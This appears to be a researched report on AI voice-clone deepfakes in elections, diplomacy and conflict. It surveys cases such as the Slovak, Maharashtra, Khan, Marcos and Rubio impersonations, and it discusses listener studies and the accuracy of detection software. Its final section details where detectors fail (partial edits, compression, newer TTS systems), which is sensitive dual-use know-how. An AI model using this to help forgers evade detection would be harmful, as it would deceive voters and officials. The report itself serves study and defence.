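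| **Sule and Mehta:** cash in the bitcoins | Night before the vote | Sule, by polling day | Polling day; detectors and voice comparison | No published count | BJP, Ajit Pawar | Pawar said he recognised Sule |
| **Patole and Gupta:** demands cash | Night before the vote | Patole, by polling day | Inconclusive; too short for detectors, but the voice did not match | No published count | BJP, Ajit Pawar | Pawar said he recognised Patole |
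| **Gupta and Mehta, two clips:** discuss the bitcoin scheme | Night before the vote | No exact time known | Polling day; detectors and odd pronunciation | No published count | BJP | None |
| **Šimečka and Tódová:** plan to rig the vote | Two days before the vote | Newspaper, under 4 hours | AFP, under 10 hours; unnatural voices and other anomalies | About 130,000 views on Facebook and Instagram | Harabin, Marček | Anecdotes of people who believed it |
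| **Biden:** save your vote for November | Two days before the vote | White House, next day | Next day; state officials, later confirmed by the maker | 9,581 calls | None | One recipient may have believed it; trial witnesses still voted |

Seven of the nine recordings appeared within two days of a vote. This fits the early warnings, but it may also reflect which recordings attract attention. Journalists had spent years expecting a fake on the eve of an election, and one that appeared in a quiet month would have been less newsworthy. The Starmer clips also came out when political reporters were all watching him.

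The main targets were all well-known politicians with plenty of recorded speech. In several cases the forger added a less famous person, such as a journalist or a police officer, to make the recording a conversation. This gives listeners an apparent reason for the recording to exist, but it also adds people who can deny it and voices that fact-checkers can examine.

The allegations built on things that some voters already suspected. Many Slovaks feared electoral fraud, and Maharashtra had a real cryptocurrency case.

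The first known posts in Chicago, Britain and Maharashtra appeared on X or Twitter. Fact-checkers can search X and see view counts, whereas a voice note that stays inside WhatsApp groups may never enter a list of cases, so this pattern doesn't show that forgers prefer X. An account's size mattered little in Chicago and Britain, where one anonymous account reached thousands and another reached over a million without needing a politician to promote the clip. Backing from a party or a former judge probably made the Indian and Slovak recordings more believable, but nobody has measured by how much.

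The targets or people close to them generally denied the recordings within a day. Targets can do this at once because they know what they said, while outside checkers have to find evidence. Independent findings took between ten hours and three days. Their usefulness to voters depended on how long before the vote the recordings appeared. In Slovakia, AFP needed about ten hours and finished more than a day before polls opened. Indian fact-checkers worked at a roughly similar pace, but the BJP had left them only one night before the vote.

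### From leaked clips to open campaign videos

Some fake videos combine genuine footage with a cloned voice, so the forger doesn't have to generate a convincing face. During India's 2024 general election, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit ran a WhatsApp tipline where the public could send suspicious files. Its head, Raina, says in *Year of elections* that the unit saw more videos with a synthetic audio track than deepfakes.

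By 2025, campaigns themselves were using AI imitations of their opponents, often with little attempt to hide it. In Virginia, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, John Reid, debated an AI-generated version of Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined his requests to debate. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted and soon deleted a deepfake advertisement about Zohran Mamdani that drew on racist stereotypes. Hashmi and Mamdani both won, as Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) notes.

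In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues describe the extensive use of AI-generated content by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, as a turning point in campaign strategy.

These videos differ from the Slovak recording because voters can often see who made them, and fact-checkers have little to uncover. An obvious imitation can still be unfair or persuasive, as a cartoon can, but its influence doesn't depend on voters mistaking it for a leaked recording.

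### Spending on AI advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 brought such advertising to a far larger audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, listed advertisements that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reported at least 164 by early September, with spending of $80 million. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that by mid-October the count was 220 and the spending at least $137 million, or about $620,000 per advertisement.

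According to a figure published after the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 campaign. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The comparison implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 in 2024, so almost any serious use in 2026 would have produced a very large multiple.

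These totals support the forecast that synthetic media would flood campaigns, but they are a poor measure of audio deepfakes. An advertisement counts if AI enhanced any part of it, even if nobody cloned a voice. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes late attack advertisements that featured defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. The totals also leave out fakes that nobody paid to promote, which would include an anonymous clip like the one in Chicago.

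### The imitations of James Talarico

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequently imitated candidates. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in March. In it, an AI-generated Talarico stands in front of a Texas flag, calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and adds, "So true. So true."

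According to The American Prospect (2026), the video showed an AI-generated Talarico reading social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, and it carried the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters. A viewer who missed the label could have thought that he had recently said all this on camera, and with evident pleasure.

Another video was made with less effort to seem real. A Republican group called Citizens for Sanity spent a six-figure sum on a campaign in which a deepfake of Talarico, wearing a dress, sings a parody of "Favorite Things". The video is 15 seconds long, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Viewers would probably have recognised it as mockery with or without a label.

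*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. This figure doesn't measure how many videos were meant to deceive, because an unlabelled video can be an obvious joke and a labelled one can still mislead viewers who don't read the small print. Asking viewers whether they believe the politician really spoke the words would be a better test of deception.

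### What is known about the effect on midterm voters

No published study has measured how cloned voices affected votes in the midterms. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, an NPR report published after the election, Javaid (2026) argues that the advertisements failed to sway voters. Talarico won his race, and the Republicans, who had used the technology most, lost heavily. But without the advertisements, the Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the videos had put people off. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

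Researchers may eventually be able to estimate an advertisement's effect better by comparing similar voters on either side of a regional boundary. Campaigns buy television time by region, so voters on one side would have seen the advertisement often while those on the other did not. The comparison would work only if the campaigns hadn't also spent more on other campaigning in the same places.

Even that would not isolate the effect of the cloned voice, because the Talarico video contained real posts that many Texans might have disliked in any format. To measure what the imitation added, an experimenter would have to show some people the deepfake and others the same posts as plain text or in an actor's voice.

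*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises work from a meeting held days before the vote. Much of that work concerns other questions, about election officials and the accuracy of chatbots. In a survey presented there, officials worried that AI-generated content might undermine public trust in elections. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported a related fear among experts that voters would start to doubt genuine material.

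### Cloned candidates who ask for money

In October 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voters' personal data, rather than to change votes (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). The schemes included fake political action committees (groups that raise money for campaigns), bogus investment pools and false voter registration pages.

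A forger who fakes a candidate's voice to ask for donations wants listeners to like the candidate, so the most promising victims are loyal supporters, the people least likely to believe a scandalous recording. They may also be less suspicious, because they expect campaigns to ask for donations.

The harm is easier to document than a changed vote because a stolen payment leaves a bank record and a victim with a reason to complain. It could still affect politics if donors became reluctant to give to real campaigns, or if someone who used a false registration page found at the polling station that they weren't registered.

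## Fake recordings in diplomacy, conflict and public order

A scammer who clones a candidate's voice to ask for money has to fool only one donor at a time, and someone who imitates a foreign minister on a call to a senator has to fool only the senator. A forger who wants to start a riot or a quarrel between two countries usually releases a recording publicly.

Fake public clips and fake private calls leave different evidence. A public clip works by provoking a crowd, a party or a foreign government. Fact-checkers can study copies of it, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other things angering people at the time. A private call works by getting an official to reveal or do something, and it only has to succeed once. Its effect might be easy to identify, but only the people involved may know about it, and an official who was fooled has little reason to say so.

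### The Sadiq Khan recording

London was preparing for a large pro-Palestinian march on 11 November 2023, Armistice Day, when Britain remembers its war dead. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the march disrespectful, and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, had wanted the police to stop it. Two days before the march, an account called HJB News posted what seemed to be a secret recording of Sadiq Khan, London's first Muslim mayor. The voice swears about Remembrance weekend, says the march should take precedence, and adds, "I control the Met Police".

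In *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*, a BBC reporter traced the clip to an account called HJB News and found no earlier copy, though the man behind the account denied making it. The clip spread quickly among far-right groups and led to a spike in hateful comments about Khan. The owner of one account that helped it spread, which had more than 58,000 followers, later apologised to Khan for sharing it.

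By the day of the march, specialist police officers had reviewed the recording, described it as "artificial audio" and found no criminal offence, according to the BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*. But the police were an awkward source for a correction, because the faked voice boasted that they did what Khan told them. The real mayor oversees the force but does not direct its operations. Full Fact gave another reason to doubt the recording, noting that Khan had publicly called the commemorations "a hugely important part of our national calendar".

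On the Saturday, counter-protesters, including some with far-right connections, clashed with police. TechInformed reported 145 arrests that day. Khan later told the BBC that the fake had inflamed the situation and that "we almost had serious disorder".

Khan, who was the target of the fake, was describing harm that nearly happened. There were clashes and arrests, but nobody has published evidence linking them to the recording. The row over the march began before the clip appeared and gave counter-protesters a reason to turn up even without it. Better evidence would have to come from people in the crowd, such as messages that mention the recording as they decided whether to go. Online abuse is the only harm the BBC's reporting ties directly to the clip.

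On 3 December 2026, an X account devoted to local crime in Los Angeles posted a 23-second recording in which a voice like Mayor Karen Bass's makes harmful remarks about immigrants. MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026) reported that Bass called the recording fake the next day and said it "poses a serious threat to public trust". The report came too soon for anyone to have measured the recording's effect.

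### A fake order to retaliate against China

In April 2024 a slideshow of ships in the South China Sea circulated in the Philippines, with a voice imitating President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The voice says he has told soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". It also describes a supposed secret agreement between China and his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte, as treason. Ten days before the clip reached TikTok, the real Marcos had said that the idea of such an agreement horrified him. The forger had exaggerated a position Marcos held, and the clip circulated shortly before the Philippines began military exercises with the United States.

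In a master's dissertation, *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, Zagrusvon (2025) estimated that the fake order went unanswered for between 72.5 and 96.5 hours. The original video and the YouTube channel that posted it, Dapat Balita, had both disappeared, so Zagrusvon used data from outside analytics services to place the upload in the 24 hours after 8 pm on 19 April. The president's communications office posted its denial on Facebook on 23 April, at 8:31 pm by Zagrusvon's calculation. The dissertation converts between time zones inconsistently in one place, but other reports confirm the date of the denial, so three to four days is about right.

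The early national reports that Zagrusvon collected all came after the denial and mostly repeated it. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking group, published *Audio clip of Marcos calling Duterte's 'gentlemen's agreement' with China treason FAKE* (2024) on 10 May. By then, one TikTok copy had 149,900 likes and 11,800 comments, and presumably a much larger audience.

The false order to use force circulated for three days before the denial, long enough for anyone in the Philippine or Chinese armed forces who was inclined to act on the recording to do so. There is no public evidence that anyone did. The Philippine government nevertheless treated the clip as a danger to foreign relations and national security. Maitem, in *'Audio deepfake' of Marcos Jnr ordering military action against China*, reported serious concern among officials in Manila.

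Zagrusvon shows that the moment was tense and the response slow, which is evidence of a risk of escalation but not of escalation itself. The dissertation also includes a picture of a confrontation between China and the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, after the clip circulated. Their ships had confronted each other there before, so the timing doesn't show that the clip contributed.

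The documented consequences were investigations and takedowns. The justice secretary ordered an inquiry, and government agencies worked with Google, Meta, TikTok and X to remove copies. Officials blamed a "foreign actor", according to the South China Morning Post's *Philippines says 'foreign actor' behind Marcos Jnr deepfake urging military action*. Two days after that report, a deputy speaker of the Philippine House suggested that the clip had come from the country's south.

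### The Bashir recordings in Sudan's civil war

The fake recordings that took longest to debunk came from Sudan. In August 2023, four months after fighting broke out between the army and a paramilitary force, a TikTok channel called The Voice of Sudan began posting "leaked recordings" of Omar al-Bashir, the former ruler whom the army had overthrown in 2019. The campaign received hundreds of thousands of views, according to the BBC's *AI: Voice cloning tech emerges in Sudan civil war* (2023).

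The AI Incident Database's *Omar al-Bashir* reports that experts traced several of the recordings to unrelated broadcasts by a political commentator. The forger had apparently used voice conversion. Investigators could therefore play the original broadcast next to the fake, which was better evidence than an unnatural sound.

According to the AI Incident Database, the campaign began around 20 August. The BBC published its investigation about 45 days later, on 4 October, and TikTok removed the account. Bashir was in custody and could not issue a quick denial.

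Nobody has shown that the recordings changed what a commander, a militia or a foreign government did. Few journalists or researchers could work freely in Sudan, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in London. Other forgers targeted the living participants and foreign powers. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* describes the recording of the army chief, Burhan, and a fake video in which the US ambassador announces a plan to reduce Islam's influence in the country.

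### Donald Trump Jr and JD Vance

Two American clips in early 2025 drew much quicker responses. In February, while President Trump was trying to end the war in Ukraine, a voice like that of his eldest son, Donald Trump Jr, said the US should have been sending weapons to Russia. Good Morning America's *Amid Russia-Ukraine negotiations, fake audio circulates of Donald Trump Jr. supporting Russia* reported over 1.8 million views and at least 6,600 shares on X. The oldest copy its reporters found was a Telegram post by a pro-Russian account with more than 200,000 followers.

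The forger presented the recording as part of a podcast episode from 25 February. FactCheck.org's *Posts Share Bogus Audio of Donald Trump Jr. Supporting Arms for Russia* (2025) found that nothing in the real episode matched it. Fact-checkers can easily test a fake that is attributed to a public source, which may be another reason for forgers to present their fakes as secret recordings.

An official Democratic Party account posted the clip and later deleted it. This is a documented case of people in a political organisation acting on a fake, but the action was a social media post. The recording could have added little to what foreign governments already knew, because the president had claimed a week earlier that Ukraine "started" the war, and his son held no government office.

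In March 2025 a muffled recording circulated in which Vice President JD Vance seemed to complain that Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, was making him look bad. Vance's communications director called it fake the same day. Abels (2025) debunked it the next day in *Why you should be skeptical of that 'leaked' audio of JD Vance*, citing an expert's analysis and the lack of any account of where the recording came from. Some X users appeared to have added distortion when they reposted it.

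The recording spread widely despite the quick denial. One TikTok post reached 1.9 million views by the next day and one X post reached 1.4 million, according to NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online. The liberal site Daily Kos published a story about the recording while admitting that it was unverified. If the aim was to turn Vance and Musk against each other, the obvious weakness was that Musk could ask Vance about it. No public evidence suggests that the recording affected their relationship or any White House decision.

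### Fake voices in the conflicts of 2026

People used one fake recording to explain two military operations. In it, an imitation of Trump's voice shouts at advisers to stop the release of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, even if they have to start a war. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a Facebook post of the clip got over 2 million views. PolitiFact traced the audio to a TikTok video from 18 November 2025. Someone had since joined it to a genuine exchange in which Trump tells a reporter that he had been shouting at people.

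The clip circulated again after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran on 28 February (MEAWW, *Did Trump say he'd start a war*). It could have affected how people judged both operations, but nobody has measured whether it did.

During the Iran war, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he appeared to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to take to the streets. He does not speak Farsi, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reported that the audio was AI-generated. Because the video came from his own account, he presumably wanted to send the message. Detecting a synthetic voice is therefore not enough to determine whether a government endorses what it says.

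In Ukraine, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated fake videos in which two members of parliament appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos got about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky also appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender in a deepfake at the start of the Russian invasion in 2022, but they kept fighting.

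Observers quoted by Brookings described an unprecedented volume of AI-generated content in the conflict in Iran. But there is still no publicly confirmed case of a fake voice prompting troop movements or changing a government's policy, and the Manifold prediction market on whether a fake would trigger a US military incident resolved "no" in 2025.

The table compares the public clips that depended mainly on an imitated voice.

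| Person imitated | First known appearance | First denial | First independent debunk | Who acted or responded | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 9 November 2023 | Within two days | Police, within two days | Far-right groups shared it; police reviewed it | Spike in online abuse |
| Bashir | About 20 August 2023 | None known | BBC, after about 45 days | TikTok removed the account | None known |
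| Marcos | 19 or 20 April 2024 | After three to four days | VERA Files, after about 20 days, if not others earlier | Justice secretary ordered an inquiry; platforms removed copies | Official time and effort |
| Trump Jr | By 26 February 2025 | By 26 February | By 26 February | Democratic Party account posted and deleted it | None known |
| Vance | 23 March 2025 | Same day | Next day | Daily Kos published a story | None known |
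| Trump | 18 November 2025 | No exact time known | No exact time known | Users reposted it during two conflicts | None known |
| Bass | 3 December 2026 | Next day | None known | Bass denounced it | None known |

### Calls and messages to officials

Impersonation can succeed without reaching the public. In May 2025, senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. According to SecurityWeek, some heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the impersonator had used a contact list stolen from her personal phone, but the calls did not come from her number.

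The impersonator asked one lawmaker for a list of people the president might pardon, according to The Western Journal. Other messages asked questions whose answers Wiles should already have known, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. The FBI told the White House that it did not suspect a foreign country, and later briefed congressional staff on securing their phones. Nobody has publicly established what, if anything, the recipients gave away.

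The following month, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the likely aim was to gain access to information or accounts.

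The department sent that warning to its embassies and consulates on 3 July, about two and a half weeks after the account appeared. One official said the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). This is the best public evidence on the outcome, but the official was anonymous and had an interest in sounding reassuring. The department also may not have known what a foreign minister had replied.

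An impersonator who contacts several people needs only one to respond. Suppose each of the five had a 10% chance of revealing something useful. The chance that at least one of them did would be:

**1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%**

If every target first called Rubio's office on a number they already had, and this stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, each target's chance of revealing something would fall to 1%. The chance of at least one success would fall to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a simple habit of calling back can matter more than getting better at recognizing fakes.

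A case in September 2024 came closer to success. Ben Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's recently departed foreign minister. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Cardin became suspicious because the questions were out of character, especially those about the coming US election. The caller also asked whether Cardin supported giving Ukraine long-range missiles.

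Cardin ended the call and reported it to the State Department, where officials told him it was a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin's deepfake debacle*. The video image did not reveal the impersonation, and knowing how Kuleba normally behaved was more useful for detecting it. There is no public account of what Cardin said before he hung up. Senate security officials warned other lawmakers, and committee staff were told to check the numbers and email addresses of powerful people who contacted them.

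The real Kuleba said he was "99 percent sure" that Russian pranksters were behind the call. Pranksters who learn no secrets can still gain something by recording and publishing the victim's answers. Those replies would be real, and much harder for a politician to disown than a cloned voice. Earlier in 2024, David Cameron, then Britain's foreign secretary, had himself announced that he had taken part in a call with someone posing as a former Ukrainian president, which left the hoaxers less to reveal.

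### What the genuine Taurus recording did

A genuine recording of officials can cause trouble that a forgery usually can't. On 1 March 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, published a 38-minute recording of a call between German air force officers. They were discussing how Ukraine might use Taurus, a long-range German cruise missile, and whether it could destroy the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had refused to supply the missile.

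The German government confirmed within about a day that someone had intercepted the officers' call. It began an investigation, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said one participant had joined over an insecure connection from Singapore. The officers had mentioned British personnel in Ukraine, which embarrassed Britain. Russian officials presented the call as proof that Germany was preparing to take part in the war.

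Unlike the Marcos clip, the recording disclosed real military discussions and a security failure. German officials could dispute Russia's interpretation but could not end the story by denying that the conversation had happened. The consequences were easy to document because ministers had to explain themselves to parliament, the press and their allies.

Even so, the leak did not visibly change the most important decision, as Scholz opposed sending Taurus both before and after it. The recording also did not lead to war between Russia and Germany, although in it German officers discussed blowing up a Russian bridge. A fake with similar content would probably have had even less effect than this authentic leak, because Germany could have denied it. The comparison is weaker for a fake with far more shocking content, because a forger, unlike an eavesdropper, can choose what the speakers say.

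A wartime recording from Iran in 2026 was harder to authenticate. In it, a man said to be Mazaher Hosseini, an official in the office of the late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, describes how Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, narrowly survived a missile strike. The newspaper that obtained the recording said it had independently verified it, according to Annahar's *Leaked Recording exposes narrow escape of Iran's Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. But The Probe described its authenticity as uncertain. Outsiders could confirm the Taurus call because the German government admitted it was real, but a government at war may prefer to leave its enemies unsure whether a recording is real.

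### How governments check, and what stops them

A government can usually check an alarming recording against other evidence instead of relying on how it sounds. Its diplomats can call the other side on a known number or ask their embassy to enquire. Intelligence officers can compare the words with intercepted messages and with ship and troop movements. After the Marcos clip, Chinese officials could have watched for changes in the movements of Philippine vessels. Philippine officers receive orders through a chain of command, so a presidential order that appeared on YouTube but did not come through that chain should have looked wrong to them at once.

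The same principle applies to faked videos. In November 2026 the Financial Times found that Russian units were using AI-generated videos to claim control of Ukrainian towns they did not hold, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). A Ukrainian commander with soldiers or a drone in the town can check the claim without analysing the video, but a reader abroad can't.

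These checks help only if they finish before a decision is due. A minister with a week to answer a suspicious message can wait for an embassy to reply, but an officer who thinks an attack is minutes away may not be able to. Chesney and Citron's idea of a decisional chokepoint therefore applies to military crises as well as elections. The known cases were less urgent. Londoners had about two days between the first post of the Khan clip and the march, and Cardin could hang up at any time.

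Crowds have the fewest ways to check whether a recording is real. Someone deciding whether to join a counter-protest can't call the mayor, and may distrust both the mayor's office and the police. A fake clip released publicly can therefore be more dangerous among a crowd than in a foreign ministry, even when ministers would lose more by being wrong.

Secrecy can also make it harder for an official to check a recording. A lawmaker who thinks the president's chief of staff wants a confidential list of pardons may hesitate to ask colleagues about it. NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation, describes a video made to explain why the public had not heard the voice of Iran's leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. According to the video, a recording could reveal the dimensions of his throat, his heart rate and his level of stress. The video also repeated a report, attributed to Israeli intelligence officers,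 that he sent messages through couriers who did not know the whole chain. If that is accurate, a recipient would struggle to trace a false message to its source, and there would be little recent speech for a forgery to contradict.

Weak institutions also remove protection against fake recordings. In Sudan, two armed forces were fighting over who should govern, so no official spokesperson could have settled for both sides whether a recording was real. The Philippines had a working government and several agencies responsible for cybersecurity, yet its denial took days. It might have told another government the truth much sooner by phone, but the public had to wait for the announcement.

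Good checks also can't restrain leaders who want to believe a fake or find it useful to pretend they do, and they can't prevent the public anger during negotiations that worried Chesney and Citron. Showing that such anger had blocked a deal would require records or testimony that a government had been ready to agree and drew back because of the reaction to the recording. None of the cases here has produced such evidence.

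## How fake recordings are exposed and how reliable the methods are

A government that doubts a recording can call the other party to check, but journalists and fact-checkers usually have to rely on the clip itself, how it spread online and what the people supposedly speaking in it are willing to say. Any of this evidence can be misleading, and the sound of the voice is among the least reliable kinds.

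### Checking a suspect clip

Fact-checkers usually begin by looking for the first upload, as Demagog did with the Slovak beer-price clip. Platforms may compress a clip again each time someone reposts it, so an early copy preserves more of the original sound. It may also have a caption or date that later copies lack. The uploader's history can help too, as it did with the first Starmer clip. But the search often ends at a forwarded WhatsApp message, because outsiders can't see who sent it first.

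The next step is to ask the people supposedly recorded. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of Demagog told Wired that a fact-check can't rest only on what politicians say. The most useful questions have answers that someone else can confirm, such as where the politician was when the recording was supposedly made. Whoever posted the clip may be able to supply a longer version or the original file. A refusal proves little, because a genuine leaker may be protecting a source.

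Checkers can then compare the voice with authenticated speech. Barrington and colleagues played 304 people pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes to every pair of real clips from one person, to 83% of pairs that matched a real clip with a clone, and to 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. A voice that sounds right is therefore only weak evidence that a clip is real, though one that sounds wrong does count against it. Mispronunciations can be more revealing, such as the mangled Indian names in one of the Maharashtra recordings.

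Analysts can also check the background sound. The echo should match the room where the recording was supposedly made, and the background noise should continue without breaks under the speech. However, forgers can add echo and noise, and a spliced recording keeps most of its real background.

A forger who splices words or uses voice conversion starts with somebody's real speech, and finding that source can show that the recording is fake, as it did for several of the Bashir recordings in Sudan. This works best when the source is public. If someone altered a speech to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, a journalist could compare the clip with the copy in the chamber's sound archive. The method doesn't work for a private call that a forger wrote from scratch, because there is no original.

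According to Raina, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a suspicious file through several detection programs and, if at least three indicate AI, sends it to outside forensic specialists. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who submitted the file. It has also referred cases to ElevenLabs, which banned users who had generated voices to spread misinformation.

Fact-checkers who publish a finding also have to explain how sure they are of it. Jakub Śliż, head of the Polish fact-checking group Pravda Association, asked in Wired how he was supposed to tell readers that a program he couldn't see inside had rated something 87% AI-generated. It helps to separate the claim that the person never said the words from the claim that AI produced them, because the evidence for one can be much stronger than for the other, as Full Fact found in the Starmer case. Short labels tend to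 omit such distinctions. Facebook labelled the beer-price clip as having an edited "photo or image", although the important fake was the voice.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

Listeners missed many fakes even before the current generation of software. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), about half of the 529 participants heard 20 English or Mandarin clips one at a time and judged whether each was real. They recognised 73% of the fakes, with no difference between the languages. The other participants heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time. The clips in each language used only one speaker, a woman reading aloud, and few participants would have known her.

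The table shows results from studies in which people judged one voice at a time. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50% across fake and real voices.

| Study | Listeners | Fake voices | Fakes recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Mai and colleagues | 260 | One speaker per language | 73% | 68% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones of 220 speakers | 61% | 67% |
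| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 40 clones, with breaths and noise removed | 42% | 62% |
| Müller | 1,768 | Output of 138 systems | 71% | 64% |

The studies used different recordings and software, so the table does not show change over time. Müller's 71% also covers a wide range. Listeners recognised only 61% of fakes from commercial services and 66% from models that predict sound codes, compared with 75% and 77% for two other common designs. A political forger would most likely use a commercial service or a downloadable model that predicts sound codes.

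Müller, who also works for the voice-cloning company Resemble AI, argues that people have come to distrust real speech and have not become worse at hearing flaws in fakes. But they may also have become worse at hearing flaws. In 2021 listeners labelled 73% of fakes and 27% of real clips as fake, a gap of 46 percentage points. In 2026 they labelled 71% of fakes and 36% of real clips as fake, a gap of 35 points. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they should have caught more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. The clips came from different collections in the two years, which could explain part of the change.

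Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study also did better on longer clips. The clips averaged about five seconds, whereas the Biden robocall lasted 40 seconds, so its recipients had more audio to judge than most laboratory participants. But a phone line removes some of the sound, and the recipients had no reason to expect a test.

### When nobody asks whether a voice is real

Listeners have extra help in judging political speeches because they know how the speaker usually sounds. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, people were 24 percentage points more accurate with audio than with a transcript. A later experiment with 1,006 people used fakes made with text-to-speech software. Accuracy was 58% with a transcript, 65% with audio and 74% with video and sound, so hearing the voice added only seven points over reading the transcript. The researchers had also stopped telling participants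 after each answer whether they were right, which may explain part of the drop from 24 points to seven.

Real video can make a fake voice more credible. Groh and colleagues played 206 people real speeches by Biden and Trump, half of them re-voiced by an actor. Participants attributed 55% of the clips to the actor when they heard only the audio, and 45% when the original video was added. This effect is a concern for fakes that put a cloned voice over real footage.

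All these experiments told people to look for fakes. In another, Groh and colleagues only asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. Participants expressed suspicion about 13% of the fake audio clips and 9% of the real ones. For video with sound, the figures were 32% and 6%. Some participants may have had doubts they didn't write down, but 60% or 70% accuracy in a listening test probably still overstates how often a voter would question a fake.

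Genuine leaks can also look fake. In another experiment in the series, the real video that people most often mistook for a fake showed Barack Obama caught on an open microphone talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president. Viewers had good reason to be suspicious, since people rarely see presidents talk like that, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real scandal.

### Where detection software fails

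A detector is a program trained on real and synthetic speech. It gives each clip a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more real recordings. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real clips wrongly flagged. A rate of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than guessing.

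Müller tested a detector on the same clips the listeners heard, and it was right 94.5% of the time. But the clips came from public collections, and Müller had trained the detector partly on public data, so it may have learned from similar recordings.

Gris and colleagues tested detectors on 2,000 real recordings of 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and 36,000 fakes they made from those recordings. Three detectors that had equal error rates of about 1% on a standard benchmark had rates of 50%, 54% and 34% on this much harder test. One flagged 91% of the fakes but also 90% of the real speeches, so its results were almost useless for telling them apart. The best, DF-Arena-1B, flagged 42% of the real speeches and missed 25% of the fakes.

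The detector's performance depended heavily on which text-to-speech system had made the voice. It caught every fake from three of the five systems, but only 61% from a fourth and 48% from the freely downloadable Qwen3-TTS. It may have missed these fakes because the software was newer, because the speech was in Portuguese, or both. Gris and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two explanations. They cite a test on Portuguese audiobooks in which detectors trained on English had equal error rates of 31% to 63%.

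Partly edited speech was even harder to detect. When a language model chose the smallest change that would alter a speech's meaning, DF-Arena-1B flagged only 9.5% of the edited speeches. One reason is that it analyses only the first four seconds of a clip, and many of the edits came later. But when Gris and colleagues ran it on whole recordings in overlapping four-second pieces, it still flagged only 16%. It flagged 42% of untouched speeches, more than in either test of edited ones, so the way the researchers prepared the files may also have affected the scores. A clean result from this detector is almost no evidence that a speech has not had a word changed.

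Ordinary background noise and file conversion can make a detector miss fakes or flag real recordings. With loud background chatter, DF-Arena-1B missed 22% of the fakes it had previously caught. It flagged 95% of real recordings as fake after they were converted to OGG, a compressed audio format, compared with 19% after conversion to MP3. WhatsApp stores voice messages as OGG files, though its compression settings may differ from those in the test.

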